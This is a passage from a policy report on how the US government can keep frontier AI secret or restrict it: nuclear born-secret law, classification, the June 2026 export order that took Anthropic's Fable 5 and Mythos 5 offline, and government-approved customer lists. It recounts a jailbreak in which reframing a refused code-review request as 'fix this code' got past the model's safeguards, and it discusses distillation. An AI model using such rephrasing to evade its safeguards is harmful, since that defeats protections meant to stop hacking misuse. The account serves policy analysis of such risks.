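Nuclear weapons information is the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Information belongs to the category no matter who produced it or paid for it, and stays there until the government removes it. The U.S. Code (1980) reflects this difference by defining classified information, for criminal trials, as anything the government has determined needs protection, plus any Restricted Data.

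Lawyers call the nuclear weapons information covered by the Atomic Energy Act "born secret". In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources to show how easy it was. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, recount that the government classified his work and that the Act made it illegal to distribute.

A general AI model might do what Phillips did, because its training data includes a great deal of physics, even if nobody trained it for weapons work. Zhang and Henderson think that a model that gives instructions for building a bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them from public material. In their view, perhaps only the answers are born secret if a lab hosts the model and can block dangerous ones, but the weights themselves may be born secret if the lab publishes them and people can get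 nuclear information out of them.

To convict someone of communicating Restricted Data, the government must also show that the person intended to injure the United States or had reason to believe that somebody would use the data to do so. The government can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that officials could easily show beforehand that a lab had reason to expect harm. Zhang and Henderson think it would be easier. They note that the judge in the one relevant case seems to have taken the publisher's knowledge for granted once he accepted that the information was dangerous, and that labs have published warnings about nuclear risks from their own models, which a prosecutor could quote. This gives labs a bad incentive to say nothing about such risks, since silence would make them a little safer in court.

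Classification also makes it hard for labs to test their models. To find out whether a model can design a nuclear weapon, someone has to check its answers against classified information. A lab without cleared nuclear experts cannot tell a working design from a flawed one, and if the design works, the lab's test records now contain Restricted Data. The government's national laboratories have these experts, and CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes a growing push for those laboratories to work with frontier AI companies. Zhang and Henderson want published guidance on when a model raises classification concerns, because private conversations with officials may serve a few large companies but not the smaller ones that follow them.

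The Institute for Law & AI describes one way the government might use the Act to control AI more broadly. The Department of Energy would issue a regulation declaring that models that fail certain safety criteria are likely to produce Restricted Data, and so need a permit. The Institute considers this somewhat unlikely without new legislation, partly because it would raise free speech problems. It would also be an odd way to treat a model whose main danger is hacking, since Restricted Data covers only nuclear matters. The strictest American secrecy law therefore does not cover the capabilities that most worried officials in 2026.

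| What exists | Can the government treat it as secret? |
|---|---|
| A general model that a lab trained with private money | Not under the 2009 order |
| A special version that the Pentagon paid for | Yes, if disclosure would damage national security |
| The lab's notes on a flaw its model found in a cipher | Doubtful, unless the work was for the government |
| The NSA's test results for the lab's model | Yes |
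| A working bomb design in a model's answer | It already is, from the moment the model writes it |

### Stopping a publication

The one court case that tested the born-secret rule against a publisher began in 1979, when the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its writer, Howard Morland, had worked this out after interviewing scientists and Department of Energy employees. The government's lawyers conceded that the information was available to the public but argued that the article was dangerous because it brought together concepts that nobody had published together before. A federal district judge agreed, with some misgivings, and ordered the magazine not to publish.

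The magazine appealed, but before the appeals court ruled on the order, a newspaper called the *Press Connection* published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. Because no higher court ruled, the decision does not bind other courts.

The argument that won in 1979 suits AI especially well, because language models are very good at bringing scattered facts together. But the end of the case is just as relevant. An order against one publisher is useless once another has the same material, and with several labs only months apart, that could happen quickly. Suing also draws attention to a secret. The government's lawsuit gave people who might have dismissed Morland's article as guesswork a reason to take it seriously.

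The case was also exceptional because courts nearly always refuse to block a publication in advance, which lawyers call a prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court let the *New York Times* publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War. The test from that ruling is whether publication will cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect a scheme for classifying AI research to face the same test. They think a secrecy label alone restrains nobody, and the constitutional problem arises when the government tries to enforce it.

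Mark and Scher think the outcome would depend on what the state wanted to keep secret. They expect the First Amendment to cover training algorithms, because people write, read and discuss them. They do not expect it to cover weights, which are numbers that instruct a machine and that no human can read as an argument. If they are right, the government could stop a lab from releasing a model more easily than it could stop the lab's researchers from publishing how they made it. That would be a problem for a state that mainly wants to keep the methods from a rival.

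When Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, they thought the government would struggle to prove damage because nobody had yet seen AI cause destruction. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that the June order responded to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which had far outpaced humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. This newer evidence would help the government show that a particular model is dangerous. It would help much less against a paper on training methods, because a reader would still need chips, data and months of work before anything dangerous existed, which makes it hard to prove that the damage would be "immediate".

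Officials also need legal authority to classify AI research. Mark and Scher find none in existing law, and they expect courts to insist that Congress grant it, because judges want clear legislation behind decisions of such economic and political weight. Even with a new law, the ordinary procedures for making regulations would be slow. Mark and Scher count up to 208 days, or nearly seven months, for the approvals an agency needs before it can collect standard information from companies, and the secret may have been worth keeping for only four months. They recommend that Congress exempt the agency from these procedures, and existing exceptions for military matters might already cover part of the process.

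A strong constitutional case may not help a state-dependent lab much. Unlike Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, such a lab has little commercial revenue to sustain it through litigation. If it needs the government's computers to train its next model, it would probably withdraw the paper.

### Enriched uranium and a secret model's answers

Labs might avoid much of this conflict if they could sell what a secret technology produces without revealing the technology. The closest precedent is uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the kind of atom that most reactors need, and an enrichment plant raises that share. Some plants do this by turning the uranium into a gas and spinning it in fast centrifuges, which push the heavier atoms outwards.

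A design for a better enrichment machine concerns the production of special nuclear material, so it is Restricted Data even if a company invents it with its own money. The company can still do business, because Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 to promote civilian nuclear power and let industry work with Restricted Data. An enrichment company can sell its uranium to a power station without revealing how its machines work, since the station doesn't need to know.

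Hosted access to an AI model looks much the same. The weights and training methods stay with the lab, and customers buy the model's answers. A state could make the weights and methods secret, clear the staff who handle them, and let sales continue. The lab would keep most of its revenue. On the figures in the last section, Anthropic would avoid losing most of the $13 billion a year that a complete ban on its newest model might cost.

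The comparison fails because an AI model's answers are samples of the capability itself, whereas reactor fuel reveals very little about the machine that enriched it, even to a customer who owns a thousand kilograms. A rival can ask a hundred thousand well-chosen questions and distil its own model from the replies. It can also probe the lab's model to find out what it is good at, and learning that something is possible often saves a competitor a lot of wasted effort.

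Uranium is also easier to make safe for sale. The fuel for most nuclear power stations is not enriched enough for a bomb, so a state can allow sales of low-enriched uranium and forbid sales of weapons-grade material, and inspectors can measure the difference. A lab's equivalent is a filter that blocks dangerous answers, but customers can sometimes get past it by rephrasing their requests, which is roughly how a jailbreak works.

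Someone who steals a centrifuge design also still needs uranium, precision parts and a plant that is hard to hide, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs computers, which many companies already own or can rent. Mark and Scher make a similar point about research and conclude that secrecy would be much harder to police in AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies in general are misdirecting AI policy.

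The enrichment model still suits a state that mainly fears theft of the weights or the methods, but not one that wants a capability for itself alone, because the bank in the earlier example can repair its encryption without seeing the weights.

### A model trained on secrets

Many government users will want a model that can use information the public version lacks. A lab can provide this without training the model on secrets. The model runs on a classified network, searches classified documents when a user asks a question, and writes an answer from what it finds. The documents and answers remain on the government's network, and the model's weights do not change, so the lab can go on selling the same model to everyone else.

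Training on classified data gives the model skills that searching the data cannot, such as recognising a type of submarine from sonar recordings. It also changes the weights, and a model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them in response to the right question. Under the 2009 order, people who reproduce, extract or summarise classified information must copy its markings onto whatever they produce. The order's drafters had documents in mind. Nobody has established whether weights adjusted by training on a secret report count as an extract from it, but a cautious official will assume that they do.

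A new document that draws on several secret sources takes the longest period of secrecy among them. If the same rule applied to a model, a single report classified for 25 years would keep the whole model classified for 25 years, even if thousands of other reports had shorter terms.

Under the order, officials are supposed to put a small amount of classified material in a separate addendum where they can, so that the main document stays unclassified. Engineers can do something similar with a model by leaving the commercial weights unchanged and training a small additional set that changes the model's behaviour when the two run together. The lab can then classify the addition and keep selling the original.

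Deciding what may come back to the commercial side is much harder. The classified weights cannot, and neither can the classified model's answers, because training the commercial model on them would transfer the secrets by distillation. The difficult case is what the engineers have learned. Suppose they discover, while training the submarine model, that showing it the hardest examples last gives better results. This has nothing to do with submarines and might improve every product the lab sells. But because the lab discovered it while working for the government, the government can classify it if it can describe some damage that disclosure would cause.

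The best time to settle what will be classified is before the work starts. Agencies write classification guides that specify which aspects of a project are secret and for how long. A lab could ask for a guide that makes the data and the model's performance on military tasks secret but leaves general training techniques open. If officials later classify more than that, staff with access can challenge the decision before an impartial reviewer and appeal to a panel of several agencies. The procedure protects them from retribution, at least on paper, but it is less useful to a lab if competitors find the same technique before the panel meets.

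Without a clear classification guide, the lab's safest course is to keep its government and commercial engineers apart. This is difficult when only a few people in the company know how to train its best models. The lab must either give the government its second-best team or stop its best people from working on the product that pays their salaries. If engineers move between the groups, no reviewer can check what they remember from their earlier work.

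Separation also disadvantages the government, because engineers have to repeat the classified training whenever the lab finishes a better commercial model. If a new generation appears every four months and preparing a classified version takes two, government users have the newest generation only half the time. If the lab hands over each model 30 days before release, they have it about three quarters of the time. If a state insists on a completely separate model and does not let the lab update it from the commercial one, that model will soon be worse than what its citizens can buy.

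### Who pays for the secret

Classification determines which of a lab's employees can work on a project, what they can say about it, and what will happen if they talk. Officials do not have to estimate what secrecy will cost anyone before classifying a document, and the classification order provides no payment for companies that lose sales. Patent law is a partial exception, since an inventor whom the government stops from publishing an invention can ask for compensation.

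Classification may not hurt a lab much on contract work. The lab knows before it signs that the government may classify the result, so it can charge for the lost sales. It can also limit the loss by keeping its general model out of the contract. A lab that sells the Pentagon a secret version for $200 million, while still selling the ordinary version to everyone else, has probably made a good deal.

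Classification is expensive when the state wants to stop sales of a general model that the lab built for the market. The 2009 order does not let officials classify such a model while it remains private, so they would first have to acquire it or gain control of it. The lab could then ask for a price that reflects the customers it would lose. The government can avoid that negotiation if it can stop the sales under another law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls for this purpose.

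## Export controls: the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Export controls let the US government restrict the sale of something it neither owns nor paid for. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed them on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two newest models, and by that night no customer anywhere could use either. The controls lasted 18 days. The government paid no compensation for the lost sales, and no court ruled on whether the order was legal.

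### What counts as an export

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces it through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods, software and "technology", defined as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Both a chip-making machine and its manual may therefore need a licence.

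If an American company releases controlled technology or source code (the version of a program that people write and read) to a foreign national inside the United States, export regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule covers a foreign engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa, but not foreigners with permanent residence.

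BIS usually controls an item by writing a public rule. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular product. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation, and that BIS had already used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

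Model weights fit these rules fairly well, because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration put weights on the control list in January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned that rule within months. But a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, not its customers, who never receive the weights.

Lawyers disagree about whether hosted access is an export. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 stating that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The law firm briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) notes that these opinions were still on the bureau's website when BIS sent the letter. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already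 have it.

One argument for the government is that access leaks the technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this weak. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If object code is exempt despite that possibility, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answer a controlled release.

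Rozenshtein makes a better argument, that some answers may themselves be controlled technology. Working instructions for a cyberattack could be "information necessary" to use a controlled hacking tool, and the customer certainly receives them. That would justify controlling dangerous answers, but it would not obviously justify stopping a Canadian from asking the model to translate a letter, unless the company's filters were too poor to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones.

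### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

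It is less clear whether the government had agreed to the release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had given notice several times and the government had not objected. In a Reuters story on iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company went further and claimed that the government had approved the launch. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side. No law required approval at the time, so officials may have said nothing.

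Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power, then found a way round Fable's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another matter. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called the administration that evening or the next morning.

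Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked the company to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that it refused. An Anthropic source said that a 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no details. These accounts could all be accurate, since a company that asks for evidence and doesn't get it may appear to officials to be refusing.

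The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign destination or to any foreign person, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, adds that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off, but it kept selling its older ones.

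According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. A section of the 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation allows "is informed" letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Lutnick asserted that risk but gave no facts to support it. He also applied the licence requirement to every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented for a rule aimed at a few.

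### What Amazon's researchers had found

The best public description of the Amazon report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic sent her the report and asked for her opinion. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (Willison, 2026).

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source programs with publicly known flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked it to review the code for security issues. Fable refused. They then typed "fix this code", and it complied. In several further manual steps, they turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

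A model must find a flaw before it can repair it, so asking for a repair can reveal flaws that asking for a review would not. Moussouris did not consider this a bypass. Defenders find bugs, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she thought Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse for them.

Anthropic argued that the flaws were minor and that other models could find them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, including one from China, identified the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. It also reports that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and that every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, even its small and cheap Haiku 4.5.

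Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, came to a similar conclusion after reading an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that he had found no risk beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the report, so the letter is better evidence of defenders' desire for the models than of what Amazon had found.

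Officials still had reason to worry. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. If three ordinary words could get past one safeguard, a foreign intelligence service with time and money might get past the rest. Anthropic had warned that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

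Anthropic replied that a narrow bypass is weak evidence about the rest of the system. Its filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin, and it thought Amazon had bypassed only these extra blocks. Amazon's experiment cannot settle this, because the researchers used code whose flaws were already known or planted. They would have needed a harder target to show that Fable could be made to do something only a Mythos model can do.

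The two sides were also judging different things. After the dispute, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's bypass would score low on added ability but very high on ease of discovery. Officials' concern that the bypass took only three words and Anthropic's view that it added nothing new can therefore both be correct.

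Outsiders still had little evidence by which to judge the order. The press obtained Lutnick's letter, but Amazon's report circulated privately, and Anthropic complained on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The most detailed independent account therefore came from an expert whom Anthropic had chosen. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They requested the technical evaluations behind the order, asked whether other models had the same capability, and offered to hear the answers in a classified session.

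Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing centre. Anthropic says the centre's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Only Anthropic has reported this finding, and officials may have believed something different on 12 June.

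### Why a rule about nationality shut everybody out

Americans could technically have kept using both models, but Anthropic would have had to check every user's nationality as requests came in, starting the moment the letter arrived.

The deemed-export rule also required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals inside the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Those users connect from the same offices and homes as citizens, and Anthropic could not tell from an email address and a payment card whether somebody had permanent residence. It would have had to collect and check passports or immigration papers from a very large number of people in one evening.

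Many users also reach the model through another company's product. If a software company builds Fable into its help desk, Anthropic can see the company's account but not the nationality of the person typing. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected businesses, warns of the same problem with internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to the model without anybody choosing it.

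Failing to identify even a small share of foreign nationals could have exposed Anthropic to criminal penalties. If a million foreign nationals were using Fable and Anthropic could identify 99.9% of them, a thousand would still get through, and each might count as an unlicensed export. Few company lawyers would recommend taking that risk to preserve some domestic sales.

The company could have applied for licences, but getting them takes longer than imposing the requirement because more departments are involved. Kessler told Congress that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, while an "is informed" letter needs no formal approval from any of them. One department could therefore stop the sales quickly on its own.

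Anthropic may have had more choice about shutting down Mythos 5. That model went to a few organisations the company already knew, some of which could probably have identified their foreign staff within days. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests in passing that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, and it did bring Anthropic many allies. But the difficulty of complying is enough to explain the shutdown, since the company had only hours to act and its own foreign employees were also barred from the models.

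### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for an approved list of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained under the original order.

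On 30 June a third letter ended the requirement for both models, and Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale worldwide the next day. The company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier works in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

This partly vindicated Moussouris. As she had predicted, Anthropic fixed the problem by making the model less helpful to defenders. It also admitted that the classifier would block more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained within days that coding tasks had become more restricted.

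Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and lend its own staff to help with the testing.
- It will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them.
- It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power for them.
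- It will work towards a shared voluntary security standard for all frontier labs.

Some of these commitments continued work Anthropic had done with the government for nearly two years. The offers of dedicated teams and computing power went further, and they show that a state can gain resources from an export order as well as withhold technology. Anthropic has not published how much computing power it promised, and it presented the commitments as its own proposals, so nobody outside the talks can tell how many were a condition of getting the models back online.

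### What a narrower order would have needed

First, the order gave Anthropic too little time. With a few weeks' notice, the company could have asked business customers to certify who was using Fable and moved everyone else to an older model. That notice would have been useful only if the danger could wait. If officials believed that criminals were about to use the jailbreak, they would have had to accept a sudden interruption, but they could still have limited it to the affected model.

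The order could also have excluded Mythos 5. Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards, but Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to organisations that Anthropic had vetted, so its users did not need a jailbreak. Withdrawing Mythos did not fix Fable, and it deprived defenders of their best tool for two weeks.

Lutnick's legal ground seemed to fit a narrower list of countries. If the fear was Chinese or Russian military intelligence, he could have required licences for those countries and for people acting on their behalf. Anthropic already tried to block users in adversary countries, so such an order would have made that policy a legal duty. It would not have caught a spy using a false identity in London, which may be why officials wanted a wider order, but someone who can fake a location can probably fake a nationality too.

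Exempting employees would also have helped. Rozenshtein points out that barring Anthropic's foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The letter of 26 June exempted those staff for Mythos 5 and allowed approved organisations to stop sorting their own staff by citizenship. Neither provision depended on two weeks of technical work, so Lutnick could have included both on 12 June.

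Anthropic eventually adopted the most precise remedy, blocking a type of request and leaving the rest of the model available. To order this, officials would have had to describe the dangerous behaviour in writing, show the company the evidence and set a test for success. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the episode on the lack of a standard process for evaluating such risks and of proportionate remedies for them. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds in an existing control-list category for new technologies, so that every lab would know when its models might need a licence.

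### What officials wanted

Most of the record suggests that officials acted to prevent misuse. They intervened after hearing about a jailbreak, asked Anthropic to fix it, and lifted the controls once a new filter blocked it. The first customers to regain access were defenders of critical infrastructure. An administration official also told Axios that models at the level of Mythos or above should go through the government first, so that its own national security systems could be hardened against them.

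The order's legal form fits that purpose badly because restrictions on foreign nationals don't cover American criminals. If Anthropic had been able to check everyone's nationality that evening, Fable 5 would have stayed on sale to Americans with the jailbreak still working. Officials probably chose export law because it was the power they could use fastest, and the rule about nationality came with it.

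There is less evidence that the government mainly wanted to deny the model to rivals. That was the stated legal basis, and *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists unauthorised Chinese access among the reported concerns. But the settlement hardly addressed that aim. A filter for hacking requests does not stop a Chinese lab from distilling the model's skill at ordinary programming, and from 1 July Anthropic could again sell Fable to customers around the world. Unless the two sides have an undisclosed agreement, the government gave up the foreign ban without getting a substitute.

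The order worked as leverage, in that it forced Anthropic to act on a complaint the company had dismissed. Sacks described it as a last resort after the company refused. It is harder to tell whether the order was also punishment for Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. BIS also left other companies' models alone, even though Anthropic found that some could do what Fable had done in Amazon's tests.

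Several facts weigh against the view that the order was a vendetta. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's own investors, which had no obvious reason to take part in one. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, publicly agreed with the administration. OpenAI, which was on better terms with the White House, accepted restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later. An administration that wanted to ruin Anthropic probably would not have restored its best product within three weeks, while the company was preparing to sell shares. The feud more likely made officials slower to believe Anthropic's reassurances, though no published document shows this.

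Fear of misuse probably started the episode, and the order then put pressure on a company that officials did not trust. The order would look clumsy but justified if the government's evaluation showed that Fable gave the public a capability otherwise found only in Mythos. If the evaluation contained only what Moussouris saw, the case for a political motive would be much stronger.

### A power that no court has tested

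Anthropic negotiated instead of waiting for a court. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, filed a lawsuit asking a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that AI models may count as "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law protects from government bans. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from the firm that represented Legion, confirms that the company dropped the case once access returned.

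This is likely to happen again. A short order ends before a court can rule on it, and a lab under a long one has a strong reason to settle because it loses customers every week. Commerce can therefore keep using a doubtful legal theory without having to defend it. A general rule for all frontier models would be riskier for the government, because some company would have both a reason to sue and enough time to finish the case.

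Officials have since treated the power as available. At the July hearing, Kessler was asked how the government could make the next lab come forward when the review process is officially voluntary. He replied that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not take part.

Emil Michael, the task force's vice chair and a senior Pentagon official, gave uncooperative labs a blunter warning. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that he promised in an interview to use a range of executive powers, including export controls. Michael does not run BIS, so he could not send such a letter himself. His condition, that labs cooperate, also appears nowhere in the provisions Lutnick relied on. Those provisions concern essential technologies and foreign military intelligence, and a lab can refuse a Pentagon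 request without raising either concern.

A lab would have a good argument in court if Commerce punished it simply for being uncooperative. But, as with a fight over publication, a lab that depends on the state could rarely risk making it. One person familiar with the June order told Axios that it was in practice a licensing regime, and that companies would no longer defy the White House.

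## Government review and approved customers before a general release

An approved-customer list is a compromise between banning a new model and launching it normally. The lab sells the model only to buyers the government accepts, until the lab and the government are ready for a general release. American officials had a say in three such lists in 2026, for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. No statute covers the practice, so the terms depended on who was negotiating and how worried they were.

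### How the Mythos Preview list grew

Anthropic drew up the earliest list of approved customers itself. On 7 April 2026 it announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to put it on general sale. Only members of Project Glasswing could use it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to search their own systems and open-source programs for flaws. Anthropic paid for up to $100 million of usage, after which partners would pay $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of its Opus models.

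In late April, Anthropic planned to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, and the White House told the company it opposed the plan. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives two reasons. Officials feared misuse, and grew more worried after a small group of outsiders in a private online forum got into Mythos on launch day. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve about 120 organisations without degrading the model for government users, which already included the NSA.

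David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, was among those who thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic had signed new deals for computing power, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive. But a company spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* that "Compute is not a constraint" and that talks with the government about admitting more organisations were continuing.

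Neither side published figures. Anthropic's denial is believable because seventy more security teams would have added little to its business, and it could have served government users first. But the price of Mythos Preview suggests that the model takes a lot of computing power to run, and Anthropic then spent heavily on short-term capacity that summer.

Computing capacity is an odd reason for a government to veto someone else's purchase, because it has nothing to do with safety. The government was a customer and wanted faster access for itself. A contract that reserved machines for federal agencies would have solved this and let Anthropic sell to anyone it had vetted.

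The White House's April objection to adding 70 organisations had no legal force, but Anthropic delayed the expansion for about a month. On 2 June it announced roughly 150 new members. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes several weeks of work beforehand with partners, the security industry and the US government. Neither side has said why officials changed their minds or whether the 70 organisations were among the 150.

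When choosing the new members, Anthropic looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers compromised it. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from more than 15 countries and from industries that the original group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access.

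Published counts of the list differ mainly because they come from different dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Organisations with access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic admits 11 named partners and more than 40 others | Just over 50 |
| Late April | The White House opposes about 70 more | Still about 50; the plan would have made it 120 |
| 2 June | Anthropic admits about 150 more | About 200 |

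Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) also gives a total of 200 groups. Some counts give twelve launch partners because Anthropic included itself. It is less clear whether the original 50 included government users. The Decoder counts agencies such as the NSA among them, but Anthropic's launch announcement mentions only organisations that build or maintain software.

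### What the 30 days in the June order come before

President Trump signed his executive order on frontier models on 2 June, the day Anthropic enlarged its list. A few last-minute calls had stopped an earlier draft in May, after the White House had invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing ceremony (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows up to 30 days.

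News reports disagree about what those 30 days come before. O'Brien wrote that they precede a model's public release, while a Reuters report on TechCentral described them as preceding its release to trusted partners. Reuters was right. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process with these steps:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials and using the classified test described earlier.
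2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government work together to select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer releases the model to everyone else. The order sets no date for this.

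The 30-day limit covers only the government's head start. If trusted partners then have the model to themselves for two months, the public waits three months in total, which the order allows. The order also doesn't specify when the 30 days start if a lab has no partner stage and wants to sell to everyone at once.

If a lab hands the model over while its own staff are still testing it, the government's 30-day head start may end before the product is ready and cause no delay. A lab that would otherwise have launched immediately loses a month, a quarter of the four-month lead assumed earlier.

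The order covers only hacking, so a model that excelled at designing pathogens might not be covered. It promises confidentiality, protection of the lab's intellectual property and restrictions on how officials use the model. But like most executive orders, it creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a lab could not sue under it if an agency kept the model for 60 days.

The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) repeats this and adds that the administration does not pick winners and losers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued its export order against Anthropic under a different law.

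### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

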